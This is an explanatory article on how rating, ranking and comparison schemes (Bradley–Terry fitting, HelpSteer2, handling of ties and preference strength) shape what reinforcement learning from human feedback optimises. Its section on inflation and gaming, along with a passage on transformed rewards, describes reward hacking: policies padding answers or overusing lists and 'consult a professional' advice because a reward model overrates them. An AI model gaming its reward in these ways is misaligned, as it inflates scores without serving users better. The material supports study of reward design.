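# How rating and ranking schemes for scoring model outputs shape what training optimises

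## How a score becomes a training update

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, then turn it into a usable assistant through further stages called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. When the scores are based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The release of ChatGPT made RLHF widely known (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). When the scores come from an automatic check, such as a test that runs code, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

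A score can take many forms: a thumbs up or down, a mark out of ten, a choice between two answers, a place in a ranking, or a count of checklist items met. A difference in quality between answers affects the update only if the score records it. Two schemes can rank the same answer best and still train different models.

### From sampled answers to an update

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. For a prompt such as "Why is the sky blue?", the training program samples several answers from the policy, say four, which form a group. A person, a checking program or an AI judge (a language model that developers have prompted or trained to assess answers) then judges them. The judgement may be a rating (a score for one answer by itself on a fixed scale), a comparison (which of two answers is better) or a ranking (an order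 of three or more answers).

People are too slow to judge every answer in a training run, so developers often collect judgements beforehand and fit a second model, called a reward model, to them. The reward model predicts a score for any new answer, even if the judgements were only comparisons. Whatever the method, each answer gets a single number, its reward, and training is designed to maximise the average reward.

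Suppose the four rewards are 2, 4, 5 and 5. The program subtracts a baseline, in the simplest case their average, which is 4. What remains is each answer's advantage: −2, 0, +1 and +1. Lambert reduces the whole family of policy-gradient methods to one relation:

change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log(probability of the answer)

The gradient for an answer is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters makes that answer more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. In the simpler methods, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the update pushes a sound opening and a mistaken last sentence to become either both more likely or both less likely.

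Subtracting the baseline makes single updates much less noisy without changing the expected update. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so an equal push on every answer, weighted by how often the policy gives it, cancels out. Without the baseline, the reward of 2 would push the worst answer up too, only less than the others, and the right direction would emerge only over many samples. With the baseline, the effect of a score depends on the group's average. A score of 4 encourages an answer in a group that averages 3 and discourages the same answer in a group that averages 4.5.

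### Order, gaps and pass marks

Scores differ in how much information they contain. An ordinal score shows that output B is better than output A, but not by how much. An interval score also makes the size of the gap meaningful, just as the step from 10 to 11 degrees on a thermometer equals the step from 20 to 21. A binary score separates passes from failures but does not distinguish between outputs within either group.

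Comparisons and rankings are ordinal. Raters can add a preference strength, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", but these labels are also ordinal. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that reward-model training usually converts such labels into margins or scaling factors by rule of thumb, without explaining how raters produce them. Their method learns the thresholds between labels from the data.

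*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) classes marks from 1 to 5 as ordinal because, although they look evenly spaced, nothing guarantees that the distances between them are equal. It also reviews survey research in which the design of the scale altered the ratings. Respondents read the endpoints of a scale from −1 to 1 differently from those of a scale from 1 to 3, even though both have the same number of points.

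Unequal gaps between rating levels matter whenever ratings are averaged. Suppose one policy's answers always earn 3, while another's earn 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Both average 3. If the five levels really stand for qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the erratic policy averages 5 and the steady one 3. If they stand for 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5, the steady policy averages 4 and the erratic one 3. The raters' ordering is the same in all three cases, so which policy comes out ahead depends on the spacing between levels, which the raters never supplied. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which examines the use of rating scales in research on human–computer interaction, cites a long line of critics who hold that averaging ordinal data cannot yield interval values. Reinforcement learning aims to maximise expected reward, which is an average, so anyone who trains on raw ratings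 is assuming that the gaps are equal.

Pass/fail scores avoid this problem, because the average of ones and zeros is the share of answers that pass. But they don't record partial success. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give the example of three programs run on three tests. The first passes tests one and two, the second passes only test three, and the third passes only test one. A reward for passing every test gives all three programs zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy gets no training signal from them. A reward equal to the share of tests passed gives 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so training favours the first program. But that reward also ranks the first program above the second, although the second passes a test that the first fails.

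The paper's controlled experiment shows that the choice between an all-pass reward and a pass-rate reward has large effects. A small policy had to assemble a program that prints certain words for multiples of two given numbers, with 60 inputs as checks. With the all-pass reward, it never reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program within 512,000 samples. With the pass-rate reward, it reached that level in three of five runs on two versions of the task and in one of five on the third. Partway through training on that third version, the pass-rate policy passed 98.07% of the checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of handling the input 33, the only one to which both rules applied. The paper's own method learns only from pairs in which one program passes every check the other passes and at least one more. It reached the 90% level in every run after roughly 100,000 samples. The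 task is a toy, chosen because the exact probabilities can be computed, but a near-perfect average could hide a near-certain failure in any long list of checks.

A scale with many points may also convey less information than the number of points suggests. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask good research questions, ran a pilot in which annotators rated questions from 1 to 5. Over 85% of the ratings were either 1 or 5, so in practice the scale was close to pass/fail.

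### The penalised objective and its solution

If training pursued reward alone, the policy would end by giving only its top-scoring answers, including answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model. Write p(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, q(y) for the probability under the policy in training, and r(y) for the reward. For one prompt the objective is

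J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, which is zero when the two agree and grows as q favours answers that are unlikely under p. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that human-preference rewards and correctness rewards enter the same objective and differ only in the source of r.

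The policy that maximises J has a simple form, which Zhao (2026) derives in the textbook treatment of *From Approximation to Emergence*:

t(y) = p(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). The shortest proof, set out in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), rewrites the objective as

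J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q from t)

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q equals t, so t is the single best policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

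For example, suppose the starting model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, β is 1, and the scores are 4 and 5. Training raises the better answer's odds by a factor of exp(1), about 2.72, so its new probability is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. This is the best compromise between reward and penalty. It gives an objective of 4.62, compared with 4.5 for staying at 50% and 4.31 for always choosing the better answer, which has a reward of 5 but a penalty of 0.69. If the scale doubles, so that the scores are 8 and 10, the better answer gets 88%. If the scores instead differ by only 0.1, it gets about 52%, so training barely changes the policy.

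Actual training only approximates this solution, and some training no longer aims for it. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning models switch the penalty off. Without the penalty, the ideal optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answers, however large or small the gaps between scores. The size of the gaps then affects only how training reaches that optimum, through the advantages. The formula is still useful for describing the optimum for a given set of scores when training penalises moving away from the reference model.

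### Shifting, stretching and bending the scale

Three facts about scoring schemes follow from the formula. The table illustrates them for three answers that start with equal probability, with β = 1.

| Scores | What happened to the scale | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5 | original | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| 11, 14, 15 | shifted | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| 2, 8, 10 | stretched | under 0.1% | 12% | 88% |
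| 1, 4.8, 5 | bent, gap at the top squeezed | 1% | 45% | 54% |
| 1, 2, 5 | bent, gap at the top widened | 2% | 5% | 94% |

Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt has no effect, even if c differs between prompts. Each answer's weight and Z are both multiplied by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels. Advantages don't change either, because the average score also rises by c.

Multiplying every score by a positive number a has the same effect as dividing β by a, because the formula depends only on the ratio r/β. Spreading the scores more widely therefore weakens the penalty. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) use this scaling in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. They prove that training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, has the same optimum as ordinary pass/fail training with the scores for each prompt multiplied by k(1−s)^(k−1),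 where s is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. With k = 4, a correct answer scores about 2.9 on a problem with a success rate of 10% and 0.004 on one with a success rate of 90%, so training focuses almost entirely on the harder problem.

Heavy stretching may narrow the range of answers a model gives, an effect the ideal formula leaves out. With pass/fail rewards and a very small β, the formula drops the failures and keeps all passing answers in their old proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network cannot represent that distribution exactly and will tend to concentrate its probability on a few valid answers, since that is easy to learn and scores just as well. This is a qualitative prediction.

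Bending a scale means changing its gaps unequally while keeping the order. In the table, the middle answer ends with 27%, 45% or 5%, although every row ranks the three answers in the same order. A scale with only two levels can't be bent, because it has a single gap and relabelling can only shift or stretch it. With three or more levels, someone has to choose the relative sizes of the gaps.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes transforming reward scores before training on them. Reward models fitted to comparisons score an answer that beats a reference answer 99.9% of the time well above one that beats it 99% of the time, though a reader would hardly notice the difference. At β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by ten. The proposed method subtracts the reference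 answer's score and then applies a curve, the logarithm of the win probability, which is nearly straight below the reference and flattens above it. This reduces the factor of ten to 1.01.

The curve also changes how separate qualities trade off. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. After the curve is applied, adding the scores means adding logarithms of probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. That product is 1.8 times as large for the balanced answer, so the total favours answers that do well on both qualities.

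In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the bent reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model. A curve that flattens high scores also weakens the overall training pressure, but weaker pressure alone cannot explain a gain at equal distance. Models trained on the bent reward also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward model overrated. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected from the first fact. Applying the curve alone made results worse, because a reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero for each prompt, and without a reference the curve bends at an arbitrary place. Other language models judged the outputs, so the win rates measure agreement with automated evaluators and not directly with people.

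### Inflation, compression and gaming

Scores are inflated when they are higher than the quality of the answers warrants, or when they rise without the answers improving. A lenient judge who gives 4 and 5 to answers that deserve 3 and 4 has inflated both by one point. This doesn't affect the policy trained on the penalised objective, because the constant cancels and the better answer still gets 73%. It will mislead anyone who reads the average score as a measure of progress.

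A ceiling on the scale changes the result when a judge is lenient. Suppose three equally likely answers deserve 3, 4 and 5 on a scale that stops at 5. Accurate scores lead to probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. A lenient judge who adds a point to every score below the maximum returns 4, 5 and 5, which leads to probabilities of 16%, 42% and 42%. The best answer is now no more likely than the second, and the worst is more likely than it would be under accurate scores. If the group contains only the two better answers, the lenient judge gives them the same score, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

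This is compression, where answers of different quality receive nearly the same score. If every gap has shrunk to 0.1, lowering β to 0.1 can in principle restore the 73%, but no β can separate exact ties. Lowering β also magnifies any noise in the scores, such as disagreement between raters, by the same factor as the signal. Compression is rarely even across prompts. If the judge bunches its scores on some prompts and spreads them on others, using a single β for the whole run leaves the prompts with bunched scores with little influence.

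Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. Zhao's example is length. Raters often prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out something important, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy learns to pad. If padding alone raises an answer's score from 4 to 5, the padded version gets 73% of the probability against an equally good short one. Once nearly every sampled answer is padded, the whole group shares the bonus, and it drops out of the advantages. By then the scores look like harmless uniform inflation and do little to push the policy away from padding.

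A judge that compresses differences in quality is easier to game. Suppose a concise answer deserves one point more than a padded one, but the judge gives the padded answer a half-point bonus for length. The concise answer still leads by 0.5 and gets 62%. If the judge compresses the quality difference to 0.1 and the length bonus stays at 0.5, the padded answer leads by 0.4 and gets 60%.

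## Comparing and rating the same answers: the HelpSteer2 datasets

In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings. Its labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt by quality. Every pair in a ranking is a comparison, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI fitted its reward model to these comparisons. Many later projects ask people to compare only two answers at a time but turn the comparisons into scores in much the same way.

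A ranking contains no distances between answers, so the fitting method has to supply them.

### How comparisons become scores

The usual method is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

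Equal scores give a 50% chance. Solving for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = log( P / (1 − P) )

A win rate of 75% therefore means a gap of 1.1, and 99% means a gap of 4.6. At 100% the odds are infinite, and so is the gap. The size of the gap depends entirely on how often raters disagree. It is infinite if everyone finds A very slightly better than B, but only 1.1 if three quarters of raters find A far better and the rest slightly prefer B.

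To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is small when the predictions match the data. For a comparison in which answer w beat answer l, the Bradley–Terry loss is

−log σ( r(w) − r(l) )

If many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer A, the average loss is lowest when σ(gap) = p, where the gap is A's score minus B's. The fitted model then predicts the same share that the raters gave. But a dataset with only one label per pair treats every preference as unanimous. The loss on such a pair falls from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.01 at a gap of 4.6 and never reaches zero, so training always pushes the two scores further apart. In practice, the gaps stay limited because the reward model has to score many similar answers with the same parameters and because developers stop training early.

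With β = 1, optimising the penalised objective multiplies the policy's odds of producing A rather than B by the odds that A wins the vote, which are 3 for a win rate of 75% and 99 for a win rate of 99%. Developers can reduce this effect by transforming the fitted scores before they train the policy.

Developers can also soften the labels. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compared answers according to written principles, and the probability it gave to each choice served as the label. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%, so Anthropic clamped them to between 40% and 60%. Under Bradley–Terry, a 60% label corresponds to a gap of only 0.4 between the two answers' scores, so no single comparison could push the scores further apart than that. The drawback is that clamping gives a clear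 win and a fairly narrow one the same label.

### Two kinds of label for one set of answers

Public datasets used to contain either comparisons or ratings, for different prompts and answers, so researchers could not tell which made better training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They built on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. The prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

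Three to five annotators judged each pair. They first rated both answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each annotator then chose the better answer, marked it as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and wrote a justification. Annotators could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely for small differences. The guidelines reserved "slightly better" for pairs in which both answers followed instructions equally well and were equally correct. If two answers were otherwise equal, annotators had to prefer the shorter one.

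Ties reappeared when the researchers combined the judgements. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. Two votes for "A is slightly better" and one for "B is slightly better" round to zero, a tie. The researchers discarded the 22% of pairs that rounded to zero as too uncertain to train on, although a two-to-one vote is still evidence and corresponds to a score gap of about 0.7 under Bradley–Terry. They also discarded the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest judgements differed widely, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by a statistic that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but much of that rise is automatic because the filter removes disagreement.

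The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated closely with the stated preference (0.90). But the comparisons also captured differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Four losses for the same data

For the ratings, Wang and colleagues used regression, which trains the reward model to predict the rating itself. The loss is

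( r(y) − rating )²

If raters disagree, this loss is lowest when the prediction equals their average rating. The predicted scores use the same scale as the ratings, so a 4 still means a perfectly helpful answer.

HelpSteer2-Preference tests three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. In what follows, d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and m is the preference strength, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

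- Regular: −log σ(d)
- Margin: −log σ(d − m)
- Scaled: −m log σ(d)

The regular loss doesn't account for how strong a preference is. The margin loss, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 models in 2023, requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which was new, gives a "much better" pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" one, as though the pair appeared three times in the data, but doesn't require a gap of any particular size.

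| Rater's label | Model's gap d | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slightly better | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| much better | 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| much better | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| slightly better | −3 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| much better | −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss stays high for a "much better" pair that the model already orders correctly with a gap of 1. The scaled loss instead concentrates on pairs where the model gets a strong preference backwards. Strong preferences are also less likely to be annotation errors, so weighting them more heavily may make training less sensitive to such errors.

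### The results of 2024

All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a point for scoring the better answer higher, and its overall result is the average of its scores in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

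| Loss | Trained directly | Started from the rating-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Comparisons did about as well as ratings with the scaled loss, and somewhat worse when the loss ignored preference strength. Training a model on the ratings and then on the comparisons with the scaled loss gave the best result, 93.7. An extrapolation step, which pushed the parameters further in the direction of the second stage, raised this to 94.1, the top result on the public leaderboard at the start of October 2024. Training on the comparisons first gave only 92.2. Bradley–Terry scores can lie far outside the range from 0 to 4, so the rating stage began with very large errors.

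The researchers tested whether the second stage needed real comparisons by repeating it with comparisons derived from the ratings. This gave 92.9, no better than the ratings alone. The real comparisons therefore seem to contain information that the differences between ratings do not.

The differences are small, however, since 0.3 points on this benchmark is roughly ten answer pairs. The researchers also tested several saved versions of each model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so every result is somewhat inflated. Part of the benchmark also measures agreement with GPT-4. In the difficult chat category, the model that scored 94.1 came within 2.2 points of its closest rival on test sets that people had labelled, but trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points on sets that relied on GPT-4's judgements.

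RewardBench had little room left for improvement by then. Its successor, RewardBench 2, appeared in 2025 with harder tasks, most of which require the reward model to pick one good answer out of four. On average, reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The 2024 figures are useful for comparing losses within a single experiment, but they don't show how these reward models would rank today.

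The researchers also trained policies, including some with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies a Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself and needs no separate reward model. They tested these on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model and a correction offsets the judge's bias towards long answers. The starting model scored 38.1. DPO on the collected comparisons raised this to 40.4, while DPO on comparisons derived from the ratings lowered it to 32.6. Adding preference strength made almost no difference, as the margin and scaled versions scored 41.1 and 41.0, well within the margin of error. DPO on the collected comparisons did not improve results on every test. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it scored 52.8, compared with 55.7 for the starting model.

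Training against the reward model that scored 94.1 worked much better. With four sampled answers per prompt, it raised the AlpacaEval score to 57.6 and the Arena Hard score to 85.0. Answers also became 27% longer, even though the guidelines had told annotators to penalise unnecessary length. AlpacaEval's correction for length suggests that longer answers don't fully explain the gain, but an AI judge scored both benchmarks.

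The 94.1 model's scores on the RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Comparisons determine only the gap between the scores of answers to the same prompt. That is enough for the penalised objective, but not for uses such as keeping every answer above a fixed quality threshold, for which the rating-based model is the better choice.

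### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

An earlier experiment had found a much weaker link between ratings and comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons, with "equal" as an option, for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model. Crowd workers labelled 500 pairs of answers, and GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 42,000. They then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison. Ratings and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of pairs for the crowd workers and 42% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

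Most disagreements between ratings and comparisons in the human data involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a preference, while the higher-rated answer lost the comparison in 14.2%. Ties were more common with ratings (40.8% of pairs) than with comparisons (30.9%), which is consistent with ratings being concentrated in a narrow range. About 80% of the answers were rated above 4, so many pairs received equal ratings.

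Some of the disagreement also comes from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues used one group of 13 workers for the ratings and another 13 for the comparisons. Their measure of agreement between workers counts a tie against a preference as half an agreement. By that rule, ratings and comparisons agree on 63% of pairs, and a single worker's comparison agrees with the majority of three other workers' 62.7% of the time. Labels that combine three workers' judgments should agree more often than a single worker's, so the form of the question probably has some effect. But the 60% disagreement figure would be high even if everyone had made comparisons. In the HelpSteer2 work, by contrast, the same person rated both answers and then compared them straight away, which helps explain the correlation of 0.90.

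The researchers' explanation is that people weigh different qualities when two answers are close. Their data support the part about closeness. Among pairs where both methods gave a winner, the two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when the methods agreed and 1.28 when they disagreed. Workers who compared the answers were also more divided over the pairs where the methods disagreed.

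The written explanations suggest what changes when workers compare answers instead of rating them separately. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Workers who rated the answers separately checked each against the list. Both answers broke rules, but the second broke more, so the first got a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three workers who saw the answers side by side preferred the second. One said it made more sense, and another found the first boring by comparison. A fault that both answers share doesn't help workers choose between them, so they may ignore it when comparing, though it still lowers both ratings.

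The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected the finished system. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 sampled answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained system won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained one 39.2%, against 33.9% for unselected answers. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained system no longer had an advantage, gaining 4.3 points over unselected answers while the rating-trained one gained 5.

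A further test suggests that the labels caused this effect, rather than the loss. The researchers converted the ratings to comparisons and trained both reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss. GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons still favoured the system trained on comparisons, by 47.3% to 45%, and its ratings favoured the one trained on ratings, by 46% to 42%. An evaluation that collects the same kind of feedback as the training data may therefore overstate the improvement.

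### What a forced choice hides

Crowd workers in that experiment called nearly a third of the pairs equal. Many preference datasets give raters no such option. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to the fitted scores. They use an extension of Bradley–Terry from 1967 with one extra number, θ, which is at least 1 and sets how readily raters declare a tie:

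P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + θ exp(r(B)) )

The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When θ = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to the ordinary one. When θ = 2, two equally good answers each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third.

Now suppose raters must choose, and toss a mental coin whenever they would have declared a tie. Half of the ties go to each answer, which pulls the vote towards 50%. The ordinary model takes this for a smaller difference in quality. If the true gap is d, the fitted gap is

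d + log( (2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d)) )

When A is better, the second term is negative. With θ = 5, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.58 and a true gap of 3 to 2.15. The reduction never exceeds 0.96, so very large gaps shrink by only a small percentage, while small ones shrink by up to 44%. This makes the scale nonlinear, and changing β cannot correct it.

Raters may not break ties at random, though. The HelpSteer2 guidelines instructed them to choose the shorter answer. If every rater follows such a rule, the shorter of two equally good answers gets a higher score. With θ = 2, it wins a third of the judgements outright and another third from ties, and the ordinary model converts this two-thirds share into a score gap of 0.7. A reward model can therefore learn to reward whatever the tie-breaking rule favours.

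The obvious remedy is to let raters declare ties and fit the model that includes them. For existing data without ties, Liu and colleagues propose a correction that solves the formula above for the true gap during training. They tested it with DPO on a set of human comparisons from Anthropic. A very small model's accuracy on unseen comparisons rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with θ = 5, the best of the three values they tried. A larger, 2.8-billion-parameter model beat its uncorrected counterpart in 55.8% of decided cases according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another.

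The evidence for collecting ties is weaker. The researchers had no human data with ties, so they asked two language models which of Anthropic's pairs were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labelled 847 as ties and the other 3,553, a far smaller share than the crowd workers called equal. Because so few ties would have had little effect on training, the researchers used smaller datasets with a larger share of them. The tie model's advantage over ordinary DPO grew as the share of ties increased.

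### Making use of preference strength

Some developers collect ratings of preference strength but discard much of that information. For Llama 3, Meta used four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". It dropped the close pairs, those rated at the lower two levels, and treated the upper two as the same, so the reward model's training data did not distinguish clear preferences from overwhelming ones.

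Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose turning each level into a probability z. A tie becomes 50%, "slightly better" 75% and "better" 100%. The loss is then

−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

where d is now simply the score of answer A minus that of answer B, and z is the label for A. This loss is lowest at σ(d) = z, so a tie asks for equal scores and "slightly better" for a gap of 1.1. Constitutional AI's clamped labels work in the same way, except that there the developers fixed the limits and here the rater chooses the level.

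The argument for finer labels is that they carry less noise. Suppose 80% of people would prefer A. If raters can only choose a winner, the labels are 100% in 80% of cases and 0% in the other 20%. If they can also declare ties, the labels might be 100% in 60% of cases and 50% in the other 40%. The average is still 80%, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so the reward model can learn the same target from fewer examples. In the experiments, five levels gave more accurate reward models than three, and three more accurate than two, both on data like the training set and on data from elsewhere. Replacing some decided pairs with ties also helped when the total number of pairs stayed the same.

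This depends on raters using the labels to estimate how many people would agree with them. The researchers suggest writing that into the instructions, so that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. In ordinary use, though, everyone might agree that an answer with one fewer typo is slightly better, in which case 100% would prefer it but the label would stand for 75%.

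Afsharrad and colleagues avoid fixing these numbers in advance. Their ordinal regression of 2026 imagines the gap d on a line that thresholds divide into intervals, one for each label. The probability of a label is

σ( upper threshold − d ) − σ( lower threshold − d )

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, and A scores 1 point higher than B. The model then predicts that 18% of raters will call A much better, 20% better and 24% slightly better, while 20% will call the two equal and 18% will prefer B. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores, so if annotators use "much better" freely, its threshold moves closer to zero and the label represents a smaller gap. With the margin loss, a developer would have to notice this and change m by hand.

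A second version of the loss adds a penalty for every threshold that the gap falls on the wrong side of, so mistaking "much better" for "much worse" is penalised more than missing by one level. Both versions also need a penalty on large values. Once every training pair lies in its correct interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds keeps the pairs there with a wider margin, so without this penalty training would keep stretching the scale indefinitely. Even this method therefore learns only the relative sizes of the gaps from the labels, while the penalty on large values influences the overall scale.

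Across several benchmarks, both losses matched or beat the margin and scaled losses and a version with fixed probabilities. Models trained with them also predicted preference strength to within one level about 85% of the time on unseen data. Because labels tend to cluster in the middle, even a model that always predicted "equal" would be within one level for 55% of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference.

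### Votes against averages

When raters are divided, comparisons and ratings can favour different answers. Suppose 60% of raters give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, while the other 40% give A a 1 and B a 5. A might be a joke that most raters like slightly more than B's plain reply but the rest find offensive. A wins the comparison by 60% to 40%, but B has the higher average rating, at 3.8 against 2.8.

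A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes scores A 0.4 higher than B, while regression on the ratings scores B 1 higher than A. If both answers start with equal probability and β is 1, training on the votes gives A a probability of 60%, and training on the ratings gives B a probability of 73%. Neither result comes from an error, and more data from the same population would not reconcile them.

Counting votes treats every preference as equally strong, so the 40% who strongly dislike A have no more influence than if they had mildly preferred B. Averaging takes strength into account, but it assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that one rater's 1 means the same as another's. If the 40% just tend to use the ends of the scale, and more cautious raters with the same opinion would have given A a 3 and B a 4, then A would also win on average, by 3.6 to 3.4.

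Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training targets a single quantity for each pair of answers, the probability that the first wins when the two are compared. In the example this is 60%. The average cannot be reconstructed from the training data, because a population in which 60% love A and 40% slightly prefer B would produce exactly the same comparisons.

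With three or more answers, there may be no scores that reproduce all the votes. For example, if a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the scores that fit the votes most closely, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The developer's choice of which pairs to show can therefore decide the order. If all three pairs appear equally often, the answers get equal scores and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the model scores A about 0.7 above B, with C halfway between, so it ranks A above C even though two thirds of raters prefer C.

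The same analysis finds that scores are easier to learn when gaps are large and the comparisons connect the answers well. InstructGPT's rankings connected every pair of answers to the same prompt. HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt, so comparisons within a prompt cannot form a cycle, but each prompt contributes only one gap.

Recording preference strength can move a comparison dataset towards the raters' average judgement. If a developer applied the scaled loss to each rater's judgement separately, the 60% who find A slightly better would count once each and the 40% who find B much better would count three times. Per 100 raters, B would win by 120 to 60, and its reward would be 0.7 higher than A's. The HelpSteer2 researchers instead combined the judgements before training, keeping only the three most similar. With five raters divided three to two, this discards the two judgements that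 B is much better, and the pair enters the data as a unanimous preference for A. Applying the same rule to the ratings gives A a 4 and B a 3.

| What training uses | Fitted gap | Policy after training, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater's vote | A ahead by 0.4 | A 60%, B 40% |
| Average of all ratings | B ahead by 1 | A 27%, B 73% |
| Votes weighted by strength | B ahead by 0.7 | A 33%, B 67% |
| Average of the three most similar ratings | A ahead by 1 | A 73%, B 27% |

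Discarding outliers makes sense if they are mistakes, and filtering improved the HelpSteer2 reward model. Its RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.3 when training used all the annotations and kept the pairs with widely spread judgements. But RewardBench has one correct choice per prompt, so it cannot measure what is lost when the filter discards the judgements of a minority who understood the task and disagreed.

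## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

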